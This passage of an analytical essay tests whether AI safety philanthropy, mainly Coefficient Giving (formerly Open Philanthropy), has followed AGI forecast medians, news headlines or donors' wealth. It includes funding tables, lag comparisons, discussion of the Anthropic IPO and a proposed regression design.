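The table groups milestones that the forecast readings can't separate, and adds two periods when forecasts moved but none of the seven milestones occurred. The attention column is a rough judgement.

| Period | Forecast dates | Public attention | Safety funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, mid-2020 | Weak AGI 18 years earlier | Limited | Open Philanthropy gave $81.7 million in 2021, its peak up to 2023 |
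| 2021, no milestone | Weak AGI 15 years later | Limited | Same peak |
| Models of spring 2022 | Weak AGI 14 years earlier, general AI 17 | Little | Open Philanthropy below its peak; $32 million from the new FTX Future Fund |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Weak AGI 2.5 years earlier, general AI nearly 9 | Enormous | $33 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023; £100 million from the British government |
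| o1-preview, September 2024 | No clear change | Moderate | $168 million from Coefficient Giving in 2024 |
| o3 and R1, around the start of 2025 | General AI up to 15 months earlier, then over 3 years later | Heavy | $351 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 |
| Coding models, early 2026 | General AI 3 years earlier | Heavy | Over $1 billion expected from Coefficient Giving in 2026 |

### How the lag changes the answer

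Funders need time to act, so a test must compare their giving with forecasts from some months earlier. The midpoint of a year is the end of June, so the change in annual giving from 2021 to 2022 is roughly a change from mid-2021 to mid-2022. With a 6-month lag, it should be compared with the change in forecasts from the start to the end of 2021. With a 12-month lag, the forecast period is mid-2020 to mid-2021, and with a 24-month lag, it is mid-2019 to mid-2020.

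Only Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has enough funding totals to test this. They show whether its giving rose or fell in each of five years. In the table, "fits" means that giving rose after the forecast date moved earlier or fell after it moved later.

| Change in giving | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up in 2021 | Fits | Fits | No forecast yet |
| Down in 2022 | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
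| Up in 2024 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Up in 2025 | Doesn't fit | Unclear | Fits |
| Up in 2026 | Doesn't fit | Unclear | Unclear |

With a 6-month lag, the forecasts are right for three of the five years and wrong for two. With a 12-month lag, they are right for three and wrong for none, but only because the other two can't be tested without a reading from mid-2024. With a 24-month lag, they are right for two and wrong for one. Someone who chose the lag after seeing the data would choose 12 months and report a perfect record.

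Even that record would be weak evidence. Giving rose in four of the five years, so always predicting a rise would have been right 80% of the time. The one fall is also less certain for the field as a whole, because the FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million in 2022. The two funders' combined total fell only if Open Philanthropy gave less than $50 million that year. It probably did, since it gave an average of $29 million a year across the five years, including 2022, that lack separate figures.

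Longer lags also make it harder to tell whether funding followed forecasts or headlines. With a 24-month lag, the 2025 funding increase counts as a response to changes in forecasts between mid-2022 and mid-2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in that period, so a delayed reaction to the headlines would look the same.

### When forecasts and headlines disagreed

In 2021 the forecast date for weak AGI moved later by 15 years, though no setback was reported. A funder that followed that forecast closely should have slowed its giving, but Open Philanthropy gave more that year than in any other year up to 2023. Headlines can't explain the peak either, because 2021 had no milestone, unless the money was a delayed response to GPT-3, in which case forecasts or headlines could explain it. Open Philanthropy's wealth is a simpler explanation. Most of its money came from a Facebook fortune, and technology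 shares rose through most of 2021 and fell steeply in 2022, when its giving fell too.

If funding followed forecasts, spring 2022 should show it most clearly, because forecasts moved a long way and few newspapers covered the change. New money arrived between April and November, mainly from the FTX Future Fund. But that fund opened in February, before Chinchilla or PaLM came out, so the spring's papers can't explain why it was created. They may have influenced which grants it made, such as the $6.6 million it gave Redwood Research in July.

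Grants for AI governance give the forecast account some support. They rose from $3.6 million in 2021 to $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023. ChatGPT came out a month before the end of 2022, so most of that year's rise can't be a response to it. Governance grants also grew faster in 2022 (by a factor of 2.9) than in 2023 (by a factor of 1.8), as one would expect if funders followed forecasts and not headlines. However, they had already grown by a factor of 2.4 in 2021, when the forecast date for weak AGI was moving later. The 2022 increase was also only $6.7 million, which could come from one or two large grants.

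If philanthropists responded to headlines, their giving should have jumped after ChatGPT's release. The best candidate for such a jump is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $33 million in 2023, about three times its yearly average for 2019 to 2022. The fund was new in 2019, so some of that growth would probably have happened anyway. Open Philanthropy's support for Redwood fell from $10.7 million in 2022 to $5.3 million in 2023, although grants that cover more than one year can make such comparisons misleading.

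Broader figures don't show a surge either. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* calculated that grants for long-term risks were 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022, after inflation. The analysis left out the FTX Future Fund, so the fund's collapse doesn't directly explain the fall. AI safety grants may still have risen, because the category also includes pandemics and the underlying databases are incomplete. But the total should have gone up if donors' response had come close to the scale of public interest in ChatGPT.

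FTX went bankrupt 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so dates alone can't show which event a donor was responding to in 2023. Comparing grantees would help, because the extra money should have gone mostly to organisations FTX had funded if donors were replacing its grants, and just as often to organisations it had never funded if they were responding to ChatGPT.

The British government's response is easier to interpret, and it suggests that ministers followed the headlines more than the forecasts. The government announced its £100 million taskforce in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and Canada and Australia later committed about $56 million between them. The timing alone fits either account, because the forecast date for general AI was also getting closer during those months. But ministers who followed forecasts should have acted in 2022. The date had already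 moved 17 years closer before ChatGPT's release, compared with about nine years afterwards, and that earlier shift prompted no comparable government spending.

Forecasts and funding diverged most in 2025. The forecast date for general AI moved more than two years later over the course of the year, while Coefficient Giving's safety commitments more than doubled. Its large FAR.AI grant dates from September, and Smith reports that Redwood received $36 million in November. By then the forecast date was close to its latest point, and GPT-5 had disappointed the public. There was no obvious reason for more urgency that autumn in either the forecasts or the headlines.

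Coefficient Giving also set up a team in 2025 to work out what it should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. That decision makes more sense if it followed the weak AGI median, which stayed within about two years, or trusted its own judgement. It would be an odd response to the general AI median, which was in the 2030s for most of the year. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking thinks most of this work is worth doing even if transformative AI is a long way off. If so, moving any forecast by a few years should change the budget fairly little.

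Apart from Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, funders with figures for both 2024 and 2025 gave slightly less in total in 2025. Every funder can see a Metaculus median or a newspaper story, so if either had strongly affected funding, more funders should have increased their giving. The pattern points to causes within those two organisations, such as richer donors or more staff.

### Rising fortunes

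If wealth explains the growth in safety funding, the donors' other causes should have gained too, and in 2026 they did. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations, mostly in global health, from $175 million to $1 billion (*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, 2026). Both organisations also lowered the minimum cost-effectiveness they require of a grant.

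On 30 November, Reid (2026) announced a further increase in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, with $2 billion of the new money for malaria. Reid's reason is that Coefficient Giving expects its main donors and other funders to give much more in the coming years. An earlier AGI date isn't an obvious reason to spend more on malaria.

We can allow for growth that benefits every cause equally by looking at AI safety's share of the funder's total giving. The amounts below are in millions of dollars. The 2024 total assumes that giving grew by 50% in 2025, since Coefficient Giving says only that it grew by "over 50%". The 2026 total includes only the amounts the funder has stated for AI safety, biosecurity and GiveWell, so it leaves out farm animals and smaller programmes.

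| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 |
| All causes | about 670 | about 1,000 | at least 2,150 |
| AI safety's share | about 25% | about 35% | probably under half |
| General AI date | little clear change | over 2 years later | 3 years earlier by mid-year |

The share rose by about ten percentage points in 2025 and probably by a similar amount in 2026, so general growth explains only part of the increase in safety funding. The rest doesn't seem to depend on the forecast date for general AI, which moved in opposite directions in those two years. The share doesn't fully correct for general growth, because new donors may prefer AI safety to other causes. Donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $200 million through Coefficient Giving in 2025, over twice as much as the year before, and money from people who work at AI companies would probably go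 disproportionately to AI safety.

The biggest AI fortunes came too late to pay for most of these grants, including those of 2025 and the $352 million that Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026. Anthropic did not list its shares until 19 November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* gives the company's valuation as $1.5 trillion and reports that its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity.

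The expectation of that money could still have affected earlier grants. Smith cites an estimate that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings will create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Spending 10% of that each year would come to about $37 billion. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Coefficient Giving wants safety groups to grow before the money arrives because they need time to hire and plan. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which launched a $1 million round of small safety grants, also bases its case on billions of dollars coming from AI company employees and others.

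Anthropic has tied some of its giving to its valuation. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval, and lets the board add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. At the listing valuation, 5% would be worth $75 billion. After one 50% rise from the baseline, the fund could own 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, so its holding would be worth 2.1 times as much (1.4 × 1.5). The formula doesn't involve AGI forecasts, and the fund isn't specifically for AI safety, since the main example of its possible work is helping people whose jobs AI disrupts.

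Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. That seems right for future funding, but it doesn't show that valuations caused the growth so far. The Astralis Foundation, which takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months, then mobilised over $60 million in 2026 by August, according to Manifund. Its donors may own technology shares, but direct gifts of AI-company wealth can't explain that growth.

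The same AI news often moves both valuations and forecasts, but a crash might separate them. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are also heavily exposed. If share prices collapsed while AGI forecasts held steady, safety funding should fall if it follows donors' wealth, but not if it follows forecasts. If stalled AI progress caused the crash, funding should fall in either case.

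### Forecasts in debates and announcements

Public arguments from April 2022 are the closest thing to direct evidence that a Metaculus forecast created pressure to act. After the median forecast for weak AGI moved six years earlier, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum urged readers to prepare for short timelines, for example by accelerating alignment work. The post didn't ask funders for a particular amount or propose any grants.

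A more dramatic post from the same week, *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), relied on PaLM and new robotics results rather than Metaculus. It gave more than a 30% chance that dangerous AI was three to seven years away, and asked AI experts to campaign for limits on computing power, not for faster spending. Its author withdrew the call on 10 April, describing the post as "rash and ill-conceived".

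Commenters on the short-timelines fire alarm post disagreed about whether forecasts had moved. One saw no meaningful change on Metaculus in recent weeks, while another pointed out that a median forecast for AGI had fallen from 2043 to 2039 within a week. Either way, the author based their conclusion on the papers. The alarm and the forecast apparently had a common cause, which is what we would expect if the forecast were only a proxy.

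The commenters also disagreed about whether money would help. One thought the effective altruism movement already had plenty of funding. Another suggested paying AI companies to hire more safety researchers, but was told those teams lacked talented people more than money. An economist disputed this, saying his son wanted to work in AI safety but couldn't find an internship. If funders believed in 2022 that they lacked good people to fund, even a large change in their forecasts might not have raised their spending much.

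Metaculus did help to spread the alarm beyond people who read AI papers. By 19 April, Alexander had written about the falling median, and a blog post had repeated the news under the title *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022). (The blogger later changed the year to 2029.) On 20 April, a reply to *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022), which asked for figures, pointed to Metaculus and warned about its definition of AGI. In that thread, the person asking for a forecast was already worried by the alarm.

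Recent funding announcements don't show whether public forecasts influenced funding. In explaining its faster grantmaking, Coefficient Giving mentions that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, but it doesn't name a forecast series. The opening page of *Project Tailwind* (2026), its call for people to found AI safety organisations, warns that the world isn't ready for transformative AI but doesn't give a date. Public forecasts may have influenced the experts Coefficient Giving had in mind, but a researcher can't assume that.

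### Funders who pay for forecasts

Safety funders also pay for some of the forecasts and for the research that forecasters use. That makes it harder to treat a forecast series as an independent cause of funding.

| Recipient | Money from safety funders | Connection to forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years, which Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended in 2026 | Publishes data on AI progress |
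| Manifold | $275,000 from funders on Lightcone Commons in 2026 | Runs prediction markets about AI |
| AI Impacts | Support from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Surveys AI researchers about HLMI |

The new Epoch AI grant is more than twice what Coefficient Giving gave the group over the previous four years, so the earlier grants totaled less than $34 million. The new grant can't have influenced forecasts before 2026, but the earlier ones might have, and an analyst running a regression could mistake this influence for an effect of forecasts on funding.

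Funders can affect which questions a survey asks, how often it asks them and when the results come out, even if they don't choose the answers and the surveyors publish their methods, as AI Impacts does. AI Impacts' 2023 survey was much larger than the one before. If someone had paid for it because ChatGPT made AGI seem urgent, the money would have produced a more precise forecast just after that milestone.

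The forecast series are therefore not fully independent of safety funding, which weakens any result that relies only on the two moving together. *Announcing Trace* explains how anyone can search the grant database for an organisation's funding. A researcher should use the database to list payments to every forecasting platform and survey team, including Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, then check whether forecasts moved more than usual after research those payments supported. Repeating the main test with only forecasts made before the grants would also help.

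### A study that could test the whole chain

No published study appears to have traced how AI milestones affect forecasts and how those forecasts then affect safety funding. Andrews and Farboodi come closest, but they measured bond yields instead of funding. A study of grants could use their method of sorting AI releases by the direction of the forecast, and also test headlines as a rival explanation.

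The researcher would label the milestones before opening the grant data, using Metaculus's individual forecasts to separate forecasters' changes of mind from the effects of newcomers and the passage of time. The researcher could then check whether funding followed the published median even when only newcomers had moved it.

Media attention needs its own data series, such as a simple weekly share of articles that mention AI in a set group of newspapers. Using the share instead of the raw count would adjust for weeks when the papers published more articles overall. The researcher should choose the newspapers and search terms in advance, since different choices could change how much AI coverage there appears to have been in the spring of 2022.

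Manifund's *Trace* is a good starting point for the grants because anyone can download its data, which go back to 2003. Its sources include tax filings and an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's website, so it could also support the comparison between former FTX grantees and other organisations. The researcher would have to leave out *Trace*'s estimates, check the cause labels on the largest grants and use decision dates where possible.

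The main regression would compare a funder's AI safety grants with its grants to other causes:

*g*ₛ − *g*ₒ = *α* + *βF* + *γA* + *ε*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *g*ₛ | Growth in the funder's AI safety commitments over six months |
| *g*ₒ | Growth in its commitments to other causes over the same six months |
| *F* | How many years earlier the forecast date had become, measured over a six-month period that ended *L* months before |
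| *A* | The change in AI's share of newspaper coverage over that earlier period |
| *α* | The usual difference in growth between the two kinds of giving |
| *ε* | Everything else |

*β* should be positive if funders follow forecasts, and *γ* should be positive if they follow headlines. Subtracting *g*ₒ removes the effect of growth in a donor's wealth that benefits every cause equally. It doesn't remove money from donors who care mainly about AI, so the researcher should repeat the test without gifts from AI-company employees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives mostly to AI safety, so it has little other giving to subtract and needs a separate analysis that controls for its donors' wealth before each milestone.

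The study should report results for lags (*L*) of 6, 12 and 24 months, because a result that appears only at 12 months could easily come from the choice of lag. Faster grants would make the shortest lag more useful. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has around 40 people who can approve grants outside its main round, with a combined budget of about $20 million, and Lightcone Commons hopes to run a round every month. A real response to a milestone should appear in these faster grants first, while the timing of money that arrives only in a large annual round could be due to the round's schedule.

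Grants from the same donor aren't independent evidence, even when they come through different organisations, so uncertainty estimates should group grants by donor. They should also group grants by episode, because all the grants made after ChatGPT's release, however many, show what happened after only one event.

The small number of episodes therefore remains the main limit. The table at the start of this section has six episodes in which a forecast clearly moved, if o3 and R1 count as one episode in which the date moved later over the year. The dates moved earlier in four and later in two. There are 15 ways to choose two of six episodes, so even a perfect match between forecasts and funding would have a p-value of 1 in 15, or 6.7%. One more episode would lower the best possible p-value below 5%, to 1 in 21 if the date moved earlier or 1 in 35 if it moved later. The match is already imperfect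 because of 2025, so a convincing result would take several more episodes.
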